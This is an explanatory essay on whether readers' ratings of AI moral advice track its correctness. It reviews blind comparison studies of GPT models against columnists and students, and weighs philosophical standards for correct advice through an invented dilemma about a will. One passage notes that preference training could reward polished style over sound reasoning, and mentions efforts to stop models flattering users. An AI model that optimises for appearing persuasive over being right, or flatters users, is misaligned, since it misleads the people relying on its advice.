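# Whether the perceived quality of AI moral advice tracks its correctness

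## What ratings of AI moral advice measure

A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies to text with text. People now ask these systems moral questions from their own lives. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* gives two typical examples, whether to tell a friend that their boyfriend is cheating and whether to step in on hearing an off-colour joke. Since 2023, researchers have asked readers to rate the AI's answers, often alongside answers from human experts, and readers have tended to rate the AI's at least as highly. These ratings measure *perceived quality*, which is how good readers say the advice is on scales such as trustworthy, thoughtful, useful or correct. Determining whether the advice is right requires a *correctness standard*, a stated test of whether advice is right that doesn't depend on the ratings. It is not obvious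 what that test would be for a dilemma on which thoughtful people disagree.

### A letter and a reply

In 2023 a 44-year-old man wrote to The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. A trust fund paid him $25,000 a month, but his spouse of ten years, a doctor who worked long hours, believed he was a consultant. His family advised him to keep quiet, but the secret had begun to trouble him, and he asked whether he should tell his spouse.

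Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, put the letter to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The four-paragraph reply begins with honesty, on the grounds that a marriage rests on trust and hiding the fund breaches it. Next is a sympathetic account of his motive, the wish to be loved for himself and not for his money. The reply then turns to his spouse, a doctor who has made choices about work without knowing of a safety net, and ends with encouragement to have "this inevitable conversation".

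The *verdict* of a piece of advice is its judgment about what the person should do, or whether an act was wrong. In this reply, the verdict is to tell the spouse, though no single sentence puts it that bluntly. The reasons are the breach of trust and the spouse's uninformed choices. Much of the rest is *style cues*, features such as length, fluency or tone that can change without changing the verdict or the reasons. Examples are the reply's warmth and its remark about what else might be "lurking in the shadows".

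One of the reasons is weaker than it looks. The man had repeatedly assured his spouse that they had no need to work, because his income was secure. The point about the safety net may still hold, since a consultant's earnings can stop where a trust fund's may not, but the reply leaves out the assurance. A reader who goes back to the letter will notice the omission, while one carried along by the prose may not, and the two could easily give the reply different scores.

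AI advice also tends to have a recognisable style. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares advice from four models, three of them small and cheap, with the top-scoring community reply on each of 11,565 posts asking for advice online. It reports that the models used therapy words such as "boundaries" and "healing" more often than the community did, and at a fairly even rate across topics, whereas community members kept them for particular subjects. The models mentioned warning signs about as often as people did but did not recommend the remedies the community favoured. A reader who prefers one kind of reply to the other could therefore be responding to its vocabulary, its bluntness or its verdict.

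Estimates of how often people ask for this kind of help depend on what they count. The largest recent count comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's model, users sought guidance on what they should do. Ethics was one of nine topics and not among the four largest, though many moral questions were presumably classified under relationships or work. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a lower share, 92 of 10,000 opening requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 23 of those 92, the user's own values conflicted. This count includes only the first message of each conversation, so it misses dilemmas that emerge later.

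Some of these users want a judgement more than a discussion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) records people in long conversations about spending, dating and careers asking the AI "is this okay" and "am I doing the right thing", then replying "I'll do it" when it gives its judgement.

### How a rating study works

For their rating study, Terwiesch and Meincke took 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, The Ethicist, published between May and August 2023. They used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had finalized before May, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers. For each dilemma, they collected Appiah's published advice and a single reply from GPT-4, without choosing among several attempts. They showed the model one of Appiah's other replies as a guide to his style and revised their instructions until the format matched. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

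Three groups rated the answers: 100 paid survey-takers from an online platform, business students at the Wharton School, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7, imagining themselves as the letter-writer. Others saw both answers to a dilemma and picked the more useful one. All of them gave *blind ratings*, meaning that nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written each answer.

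Finally, the researchers average over many raters and many dilemmas. In the published version of this work, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used a statistical model that accounts for some raters giving higher scores than others, and for all advice scoring higher on some dilemmas than on others.

A lopsided vote in a forced choice shows that a preference is widespread, but not how strong it is. If every reader found the AI's answer slightly better, it would win every forced choice, while the average scores on the 7-point scale would hardly differ.

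Ratings also depend on which humans the AI is compared with. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's answers with those of students in an introductory philosophy course, using the students' best work as selected by trained raters. Being rated above those students is a different achievement from being rated above Appiah. Participants read ten pairs of short passages on why some act was or was not wrong, and answered ten questions about each pair, such as which author was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more. The ten questions are not ten independent measurements, because a good general impression raises the ratings on every separate quality (the *halo effect*).

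One of those pairs concerns a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money. The student's passage and GPT-4's both describe the robbery as wrong. The student's reason is that the robber hurt an innocent, hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4's passage refers to the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Since the verdicts agree, a reader who prefers one passage must be responding to the reasons or the style, and possibly to the length. Aharoni and colleagues capped the length, but GPT-4's passages still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'.

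Blinding deals with one distortion, the reader's attitude to the source. When Meincke and colleagues labelled the same answers as human or AI, fewer people chose the AI's. But blinded readers still see the prose, and the researchers list as a limitation of their study that participants judged the usefulness of the advice together with how well it was written. Terwiesch says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that an adviser with the skill to persuade can also persuade people that the advice is good.

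Terwiesch and Meincke measured usefulness because, they argued, most ethical dilemmas have no single best solution, so what matters is how useful the advice seems to the person facing the dilemma. This measure is sensible if the aim is to learn whether people find the advice helpful, though their raters were only imagining the dilemma. It cannot show whether the advice is right, because it defines quality as the reader's impression. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, also in Scientific American, that crowd workers reading quickly might balk at an answer Appiah had thought about at length. He may well be right, but he also needs a standard by which Appiah's long thought produces better answers.

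### Tracking

Ratings *track* correctness if they rise and fall with the soundness of the advice when its style (length, fluency, warmth and apparent confidence) stays the same. The exact wording can't stay the same, since improving an argument requires changing some of its words.

Ratings of moral advice can correlate with its correctness without tracking it. If careful thinkers also tend to write well, and readers respond only to the writing, the best-rated answers will usually be sound even though soundness has no effect on the ratings. This correlation depends on good prose and careful thought coming from the same people. It would fail for text that is fluent whether or not the reasoning behind it is good, and language models may produce such text.

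AI moral advice can be both sound and highly rated without the ratings being evidence that it is sound. If readers give excellent advice top marks because they love its prose, but would have given the same marks to bad advice in the same prose, their marks are no evidence that the advice is excellent. A rating is evidence of soundness only to the extent that unsound advice would have been less likely to earn it. Evidence that readers respond mainly to style also does not show that the advice is bad.

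In some fields, researchers can check advice against results. Scientific American describes experiments in which people learned a word-search game with advice from other players. Those advised by top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers. The experiments compared advisers rather than readers' ratings, but researchers could use the players' scores to tell whether the advice helped. There is no such measure for the advice to the man with the trust fund, which may have been right even if he tells his spouse and the marriage ends.

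### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose readers score advice from 1 to 7, and their average score depends on how sound the advice is and how attractive its style is. Both are measured in standard deviations, where 0 is an average answer and +1 is one standard deviation better.

rating = 4 + 0.2 × soundness + 0.6 × style

| Answer (invented) | Soundness | Style | Rating |
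|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer | 0 | +1 | 4.6 |
| Human answer | +1 | −0.5 | 3.9 |
| Human answer, rewritten in the AI's style | +1 | +1 | 4.8 |

The AI's advice is rated 0.7 points higher than the human's, although it is less sound. Its 1.5-unit lead in style adds 0.9 points, and the human's lead in soundness offsets only 0.2 of them. If the human's answer were rewritten in the AI's style, with the same verdict and reasons, the AI would lose its 0.9-point advantage and the human's answer would be rated 0.2 points higher.

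These imaginary readers do track soundness, since they rate sounder advice higher when style is equal. But they track it so weakly that a difference in style can outweigh it: one unit of style raises the rating as much as three units of soundness. Across a large pool of answers in which style and soundness are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between rating and soundness would be 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.32. If two answers were drawn at random from that pool, the higher-rated one would be sounder about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recruiting more readers would not help, because averaging cancels individual quirks but not a taste for style that all the readers share.

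Researchers can learn about soundness from ratings only if they hold style constant, and matching length isn't enough. Terwiesch and Meincke went further by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah's manner, but an imitation can still be smoother or warmer than the original. Rewriting every answer in one style comes closer to holding style constant, provided that someone then checks the reasons, because an editor can easily drop an important qualification while smoothing a paragraph.

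If an AI and an expert score the same even when their advice is matched for style, the advice may be equally sound, or readers may be unable to tell the difference. To separate those possibilities, a researcher has to vary the soundness deliberately, for instance by replacing a good reason with a bad one, and see whether the ratings fall. This requires a way to know which reason is bad without relying on the ratings.

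Ratings also help shape the models themselves. In *preference training*, developers adjust a model to produce more of the answers that human or AI judges prefer. Anthropic used Claude as a judge to make its newer models less likely to flatter people who ask about their relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written account of how the model should behave. If judges scored by the formula above, a model would gain as much from one unit of style as from three units of soundness, and training would favour whichever was easier to produce.

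## What it could mean for moral advice to be correct

Researchers need a standard of correctness to test whether readers notice bad reasons. Philosophers have proposed several standards for moral judgements, and these can favour different advice about the same problem. Some apply to the verdict, some to the reasoning behind it, and one to how well the advice suits the person who asked. An invented family dilemma shows where they differ.

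### A dilemma about a will

Nora, who lives in England, has looked after her mother for six years. Her mother tells her that she has changed her will to leave the house to Nora alone, instead of to Nora and her brother Daniel. Nora promises to keep this to herself. A month later, Daniel tells her that he is about to borrow £60,000 to start a business, and that the debt doesn't worry him because he will inherit half the house. Nora asks two advisers whether she should tell him about the will.

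Answer A is to tell Daniel before he signs. He is about to take on a debt he may be unable to repay, and Nora made her promise before she knew about the loan. The adviser adds that Daniel has a legal right to see his mother's will.

Answer B is to keep the promise, but tell her mother about the loan at once and press her to speak to Daniel before he signs. The will is her mother's to disclose, and her mother can still explain it to him or change it again.

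The legal claim in Answer A is false. In England a will is private while the person who made it is alive, and her children have no right to see it. The rest of both answers is open to argument.

### Standards for the verdict

The most demanding standard is truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Moral realists believe that moral questions have such answers. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* defines realism about any subject as the view that the things people discuss exist, and that they exist independently of anyone's beliefs, preferences or reasoning. On this view, "Nora should tell Daniel" would be true or false in the same way as "Tartu is in Estonia".

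The philosopher David Enoch defends a strong form of realism. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, summarise it as the view that there are objective and absolute moral truths, which moral judgements represent. Realists disagree about what sort of facts these are. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, discusses the naturalist Philippa Foot, who places moral facts within the natural world, and the nonnaturalists Russ Shafer-Landau and T. M. Scanlon, who do not.

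Realism explains what it would be for an answer to be correct, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether an answer is correct. Nora can only reason about her case, as she would if she had never heard of realism. Answer A could also have the right verdict despite its mistake about the law.

Another standard is whether an ideally informed and impartial judge would approve of the advice. Adam Smith and David Hume held versions of this view, and Roderick Firth gave it a more exact form in 1952. According to a summary from EPFL, the Swiss university, Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, perceives and imagines everything vividly ("omnipercipience"), has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because defining right action by the observer's approval would be circular if the observer already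 knew which actions were right.

Nobody can consult such an observer. People can approximate one by collecting facts and asking someone with no stake in the outcome, but it is hard to imagine how a person who knew everything would react. Nora, for example, doesn't know how her mother would respond if pressed to talk to Daniel. The observer might well approve of Answer B if her mother would talk to him, and of Answer A if her mother would refuse.

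This raises the question of whether advice should count as wrong because of facts nobody involved could have known. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) reports Julia Markovits's view that the right action depends on the evidence a person has. A doctor with good evidence for a medicine has good reason to prescribe it, even if it turns out to have unexpected side effects. On this view, Answer B could be correct when Nora receives it and still turn out badly.

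John Rawls proposed a method that people can carry out. He set out an early version in 1951 and developed it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he called its end point *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts from her considered judgements, which are those she makes confidently when she is calm and informed and has no personal stake. She then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one or the other until they fit together. By this standard, advice is correct if it fits the principles and judgements she ends up with.

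Nora might begin with two judgements, that people should keep promises to their parents and that they should not stand by while a brother takes on an avoidable debt. She could reconcile them with the principle that a promise lapses when important new facts come to light, which supports Answer A. She then tests the principle on another case. A friend tells her in confidence about a pregnancy, and Nora later learns that the friend's employer is about to offer the friend a long posting abroad. If Nora is sure she should still keep the secret, the principle is too broad, and she has to narrow it or find another.

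Other people can inspect each of these steps, which is an advantage over consulting an imaginary observer. But two careful people who start from different judgements may reach different conclusions. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism for this sort of reason, and Singer also accused him of relativism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, answers that Rawls admits only judgements on which competent judges agree, and that objectivity requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. O'Neil allows that different societies could arrive at conflicting and equally valid sets of judgements, though he thinks it unlikely. His defence is strongest where there is already a consensus, so it helps much less with Nora's question, on which competent judges could easily disagree.

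Advice could also count as correct simply because competent judges, or most of a community, accept it. This is the easiest standard to apply and the one AI researchers have used most. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models, and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with some reference answer. Some papers took these answers from experts, others from paid crowd workers, and several drew on Reddit users' votes.

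A community can agree and still be mistaken. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that predicts popular moral verdicts to one that predicts how people answer mathematics questions. A perfect predictor of people's answers would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

Combining the votes is also a problem. Snoswell and colleagues point out that different methods give different results, and that a community's combined judgements can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three judges all accept that Nora should tell Daniel only if silence would seriously harm him and the harm would outweigh her promise.

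| | Would silence seriously harm Daniel? | Would such harm outweigh the promise? | Should Nora tell him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for telling Daniel, and a majority rejects the conclusion that he should be told. A researcher who polls the judges on the verdict will record Answer B as correct, and one who polls them on the reasons will record Answer A.

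### Standards that look beyond the verdict

Snoswell and colleagues propose looking for the competence that people expect of one another in a society where reasonable people disagree. They would look for a single correct verdict only in extreme cases. In their account, a reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

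Kilov and colleagues divide moral reasoning into smaller tasks. An adviser has to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why each one matters, combine them into a judgement and notice what further information is needed. A grader can mark an answer on each task, for example against criteria that philosophers wrote in advance.

Judged this way, Answer B is better than Answer A, which relies partly on a right that Daniel doesn't have. If Nora spoke to her mother, as Answer B suggests, she would also find out whether her mother is willing to tell Daniel. But Answer A's other reason is serious, and an adviser could build a careful case for telling Daniel on that reason alone.

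Good reasoning can therefore lead to opposite verdicts. It can also lead to a terrible verdict if it starts from a terrible premise, which is presumably why Snoswell and colleagues still require verdicts to fall within an acceptable range. Setting the limits of that range takes moral judgement. An adviser's stated reasons may also have little to do with how the adviser reached the verdict. None of the 69 papers in the survey investigated whether a model's justifications were the actual grounds of its judgements.

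The remaining standard is whether the advice fits the asker's own considered values. Suppose Nora, after many years of thought, puts keeping her word above almost everything else. Answer B is then the better advice for her, while Answer A might be better for a sister in the same position who cares most about protecting her brother. The closest concept in AI research is what Snoswell and colleagues call *steerability*, users' ability to adjust a model's moral outlook as they use it. Only 13 of the 69 papers tested it.

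An adviser can check for fit by asking Nora about her values before giving advice, or by asking her much later whether she still endorses what she did. Her immediate reaction is a poorer check, because she may at first dislike advice that fits her considered values. The larger problem with fit is that people's considered values can be bad. If Nora cared only about money, the best-fitting advice would be to keep quiet and wait for the house. Snoswell and colleagues want users to be able to steer a model only within the bounds of common sense, and those bounds have to come from a standard other than fit.

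The standards disagree about Answers A and B because each answer respects something that matters. They agree much more about easier cases, such as an Answer C that advises Nora to keep quiet and encourage the loan so that Daniel will be too deep in debt to contest the will. An impartial observer would disapprove of this advice, hardly any community would accept it, and few people could reconcile it with their considered judgements. The only standard that could favour Answer C is fit with the asker's values, and only if Nora were unusually ruthless.

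Changing the facts can also bring the standards closer to agreement. If Daniel is going to sign tomorrow and Nora's mother has already refused to speak to him, Answer B can no longer help him, and most of the standards move towards Answer A. The promise is the only remaining reason for Answer B, though it might still be decisive if Nora puts keeping her word first.

### Calling advice worse without knowing what is best

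A much weaker standard requires only that advice have no identifiable defects. The clearest defects are contradictions and false statements of fact or law. Advice is also defective if it ignores someone the decision affects, or if its verdict depends on irrelevant wording. Researchers look for this last defect by asking the same question in several ways.

Suppose Answer A's adviser deletes only the false sentence about Daniel's legal right. The verdict stays the same, so the two versions are equally good by a standard based only on the verdict. The corrected version is better if the reasoning counts too. The original can hardly fit Nora's values better, since she presumably doesn't value being misinformed. The original is therefore no better by any of these standards and worse by at least one, so Nora can call it worse without deciding which standard is right or whether she should tell Daniel.

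Community opinion is a possible exception. If most people wrongly believe that heirs are legally allowed to inspect a will, they might prefer the version that includes the mistake. But their false belief would be a reason to distrust their votes on this question.

The result is a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of answers and leaves others unranked. The corrected Answer A ranks above the original. Neither version is ranked against Answer B, because one false sentence might matter less than Answer B's failure to protect Daniel if her mother delays. A partial ordering is still enough for an experiment, because a researcher can add the false legal claim to an answer, keep the style the same, and see whether readers rate it lower.

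Some defects are harder to identify than a mistake about the law because finding them takes moral judgement. Daniel's lender also stands to lose if the business fails, so someone must decide whether advice that omits the lender has ignored a stakeholder. Someone must also recognise that replacing "my brother" with "Daniel" should make no difference to the advice, while adding that he once stole from their mother might. Advice can also avoid defects by being nearly empty. "This is a painful situation, and only you can decide" contains no legal error or contradiction, but it adds nothing to what Nora already knows.

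### The credentials problem

Even if Nora's question has a true answer, she must still decide which adviser to believe. She needs an adviser only if she can't tell for herself which answer is correct, but then it is hard to see how she could recognise an adviser who usually gets such questions right. Philosophers call this the *credentials problem*.

People can check a weather forecaster's reliability without knowing any meteorology. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them, and anyone can count the wet days. The philosopher Sarah McGrath contrasts this with morality in *Sarah McGrath*, an interview episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. She says that Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard hold different moral theories and reach different conclusions, and that people who want to know which of them is more reliable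 have to use their own moral judgement. As with the man and his trust fund, how things turn out for Nora won't settle whether she was right.

One possible solution is to look for credentials. Pierson and Gibert ask McGrath about five criteria that Singer has suggested for moral experts: they reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that any undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who fully meet the criteria still disagree.

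Disagreement between advisers limits how accurate they can be on average. Suppose two advisers answer a list of yes-or-no questions, each of which has a right answer, and disagree on 40% of them. Exactly one adviser is right on each question where they disagree, so their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. In general, it can't exceed 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the share of questions on which they disagree. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two advisers who agree on every question may both be wrong every time.

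McGrath suggests using the history of one's disagreements to judge whom to trust. If Nora has often disagreed with a friend and later come to agree, after more experience or reflection, she has some reason to trust the friend where they disagree now. How strong that reason is depends on what changed her mind. A very persuasive friend would build up the same record whether or not the friend was right, so Nora should give the most weight to cases where she changed her mind for reasons that didn't come from the friend.

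A whole school of thought can be tested by its record in a similar way. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on well-being, and McGrath agrees that it counts in their favour that Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women. She adds that a fair test would compare the records of rival theories. The test would also have to use present moral opinion to judge who was ahead.

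Other philosophers look for feedback in the lives of people who take the advice. If people who follow an adviser keep finding that their troubles ease, and nothing else has changed, the advice was probably good. McGrath sees some evidence of this kind in societies, where unrest can be a sign of injustice. Such feedback may be useful for judging advice on how to stop quarrelling with a neighbour, but it works badly when doing right requires sacrifice. Nora's life, for example, might go most smoothly if she said nothing and inherited the house.

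*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) rejects the demand for an independent check. Nobody can test another person's eyesight without using their own senses, or another person's mathematics without doing some mathematics or trusting somebody else's, yet people reasonably rely on both. Nora has no independent check on her own moral judgement either, so the lack of one can't be a reason to trust herself over a friend. She only needs someone who is reliable about this question, perhaps because the friend has handled similar situations well or has no stake in the house.

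Sliwa's reply is convincing for everyday advice, but she limits its scope. In her example, you own a painting that may be a Monet, and distinguished experts disagree about whether it is genuine. You can't settle the question by believing one of them, because you can't tell which is right. She applies the same rule to moral questions on which thoughtful people disagree. Nora can reasonably take a friend's word that reading her mother's letters would be wrong, but one friend's word doesn't settle the choice between Answers A and B if equally sensible friends disagree about it.

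### Taking a correct verdict on trust

If Nora found a reliable adviser, she could simply do as the adviser told her. *Moral deference* is adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without judging the reasons for oneself. It doesn't include asking a solicitor whether Daniel can see the will, which is a legal question. McGrath's example is a man who has all the facts about farming and can see nothing wrong with eating meat himself, but believes it is wrong because his wife says so. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't find it odd if he trusted her sense of direction.

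Hills has argued since 2009 that a person who defers in this way lacks something valuable even if the verdict is right. She calls it *moral understanding*, a grasp of why the verdict is right, and analyses it as six abilities. If Nora understands why she should tell Daniel, she can follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also work out that she should tell him when she is told only about the loan and the will, and supply the reason when she is told only the conclusion. The last two abilities are reaching the conclusion and supplying the reason in similar cases, such as when a colleague is about to buy a car with a bonus that Nora knows the firm has cancelled.

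These abilities come from practice, so Nora usually can't acquire them by being told an answer. They also affect the moral worth of her actions. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and only the first man's action has moral worth. In Hills's view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change just because someone told him it was right also falls short, because although he may mean well, he isn't acting on the reasons that make the action right.

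Sliwa replies that advisers can pass on reasons as well as verdicts. An adviser who says to Nora, "Tell him, because he is about to borrow against money he won't get," gives her an explanation she can use again. Sliwa also argues that asking for advice can be morally admirable. Someone who knows that a friend has better judgement, but decides alone so that the decision will be her own, takes a risk with other people's interests.

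In *Moral Deference*, Enoch generalises the point about risk. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer. Suppose Nora decides questions like this one correctly 60% of the time and her adviser does so 80% of the time. Deferring cuts her risk of acting wrongly from 40% to 20%. The argument depends on the adviser being more reliable, which brings back the credentials problem. High ratings from other readers would help Nora only if they track correctness.

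Hills thinks deference is sometimes acceptable. She compares moral understanding with temperance. A temperate person can stop at one glass of wine, but someone who knows he won't stop there shouldn't start. Similarly, some people do better to ask a person of good judgement what to do and then do it. Her position is therefore closer to Sliwa's than it first appears. They differ mainly over whether a person who defers for good reasons still lacks something of value.

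*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation of the unease, that it seems odd to defer to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. Most adults regard themselves as competent judges of moral questions, much as two people at the same window can see equally well whether it is raining. If this is the source of the unease, then the unease is little evidence about whether moral questions have objective answers.

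Nora can also use advice without deferring to it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes trusting an adviser from weighing the adviser's reasons. A person can accept a good reason from someone she has no cause to trust, because she judges the reason for herself. This avoids the credentials problem only if she can tell a good reason from one that merely sounds good.

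### If contested dilemmas have no correct answer

Some philosophers doubt that moral advice can be correct. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) observes that a person can seriously doubt moral knowledge without being a sceptic about everything else, and cites moral differences that seem irreconcilable as grounds for doubt. The most sweeping sceptics are error theorists such as Richard Joyce, who hold that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts but never succeed. Expressivists hold that a person who says "Nora should tell Daniel" is expressing something like a plan or an attitude. Relativists accept that the claim can be true, but only relative to a person's values or a culture's moral code.

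A more limited scepticism applies only to hard cases. It accepts that Answer C is wrong but denies that either A or B is correct. Snoswell and colleagues take roughly this position. McGrath believes that moral questions have objective answers, but also thinks ordinary moral thinking may contain a conflict that nobody can resolve, between caring about good consequences and accepting limits on how anyone may pursue them. Nora's wish to spare Daniel a ruinous debt conflicts with her promise to her mother in much this way.

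Disagreement alone doesn't prove the sceptics right. Sliwa's disputed painting either is or isn't a Monet, whatever the experts think. A sceptic can reply that the experts know what kind of evidence would settle the question, such as a pigment first sold after Monet's death, but that nobody can describe a comparable discovery about Nora's promise. This difference is real, though a realist can attribute it to the limits of what people can find out.

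What ratings could track depends on how far the scepticism goes. If only hard cases lack a correct answer, ratings can still track whether a verdict is within the reasonable range and whether the reasons support it. If relativists are right, Nora's ratings could track how well advice fits her values, but she would learn little from the average rating of a hundred strangers unless they shared those values. If error theorists are right, no verdict is morally better than another, and ratings can track only the correctness of the advice's non-moral claims. For example, Daniel still has no legal right to see the will, and a researcher can test whether readers give lower ratings to an answer that claims he has.

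## Blind comparisons of AI and human moral answers

The best-known rating studies asked readers to judge one answer from an AI and one from a human. Readers who don't know who wrote the answers have mostly rated the AI's as highly as the human's or higher, usually by a small margin. These studies did not plant a false claim in an answer to see whether its ratings fell.

### Students and columnists

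An early comparison, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), used 50 letters from ten advice columns. Each of 404 people read one letter with two replies, the columnist's and ChatGPT's. Readers found ChatGPT's more balanced, complete and empathetic.

Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4 with philosophy students. They report a sample of 299 US adults and analysed answers from 286. For each of ten pairs of passages, participants answered ten questions by choosing one passage or saying they had no preference. GPT-4's lead on a quality is the number of pairs it won minus the number it lost, so it can range from −10 to +10.

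| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Reader agrees with it more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| Written by a better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

The remaining two questions, on bias and emotion, showed no reliable difference. A lead of 2.1 on agreement is equivalent to GPT-4 winning about six pairs and losing four, with no neutral answers. The overall effect size, *r* = 0.64, is considered large, but it measures how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much. Averaged over the ten qualities, the median participant gave GPT-4 a lead of 1.4 pairs. Only seven participants guessed that an AI had written some of the passages.

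Half of the acts were moral wrongs, such as shooting a dog, and half were breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. GPT-4's lead was larger on the moral wrongs (*r* = 0.35 for the difference).

These students are a weak comparison group, so the study can't show that GPT-4 reasons as well as an expert. It does show that ordinary readers prefer GPT-4's explanations to competent amateur ones, even though the selection process favored the students. Trained raters picked the best passage on each act from a pool of 68 students, partly by how much they agreed with it, while the study used GPT-4's first attempt.

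Using students as weak opponents also makes it hard to tell whether readers preferred GPT-4's reasoning or its writing. Its reasons may well have been better than the students', and its prose was probably more polished, so readers who cared about either would have chosen it. Comparing GPT-4 with well-reasoned but badly written answers would help separate the two explanations.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared AI's moral answers with those of ordinary people and an expert in two studies, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the first, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other participants. They rated the AI's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, though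 the differences were small. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, written either by Appiah or by GPT-4o. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the two did not differ significantly on nuance. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the AI's advantage as slight.

Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data ran late enough to include some of the columns, so its answers may have benefited from Appiah's published answers to the same letters. In their own study, which avoided this problem, GPT-4 and Appiah performed about equally well. When readers scored one answer at a time for usefulness, GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher on the 7-point scale (*d* = 0.08), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's.

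Readers who had to choose between the two answers slightly preferred GPT-4's. The intervals in this table are converted from the odds in the researchers' statistical model.

| Readers | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey-takers | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| Business students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% | 34–75% |
| All | 57% | 50–64% |

Only the survey-takers and the whole sample showed a statistically significant preference. In Terwiesch and Meincke's study, the eleven academics and clergy who did this version of the task chose GPT-4 61 times and Appiah 49 times. That is too few people to show that experts prefer the AI, since the result is compatible with experts preferring Appiah two to one or GPT-4 three to one.

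Meincke and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 642 people. The 212 who saw both answers without labels chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time and rated it 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which was not a significant difference. Another group saw the same answers with labels and rated Appiah's 0.28 points higher. The labels therefore shifted the ratings by 0.39 points in Appiah's favour, more than three times the gap between the unlabelled answers.

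### Agreement in sacrificial dilemmas

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked readers whether they agreed with answers to 60 scenarios of three kinds. Some had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. In others, the reader could save five people from a runaway railway car by diverting it towards one person ("impersonal") or by pushing someone off a bridge into its path ("personal"). Thirty people and two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, answered every scenario with a yes or no and a justification.

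New participants judged about 45 of these answers each. An answer scored 1 if the participant agreed with both its verdict and its justification, 0.5 if they agreed with only one, and 0 if they agreed with neither. The answers carried no labels, but participants knew that some came from AI, and they earned a small bonus for each author they identified correctly. Unlike readers in the other studies, they were therefore watching for AI.

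Participants agreed more with the human answers when there were no moral stakes (*d* = 0.58) and more with the AI answers in the personal dilemmas (*d* = 0.49). Agreement did not differ significantly in the impersonal dilemmas. The AI's advantage in the personal dilemmas was significant for davinci-003 but not for davinci-002.

Garcia and colleagues suggest one explanation, that people value careful reasoning when a case is hard. But davinci-003 also endorsed personal sacrifices, which most people reject, less often than people did. A model that nearly always gives the popular verdict will win more agreement than a group of humans whose verdicts vary, even if its reasons are no better.

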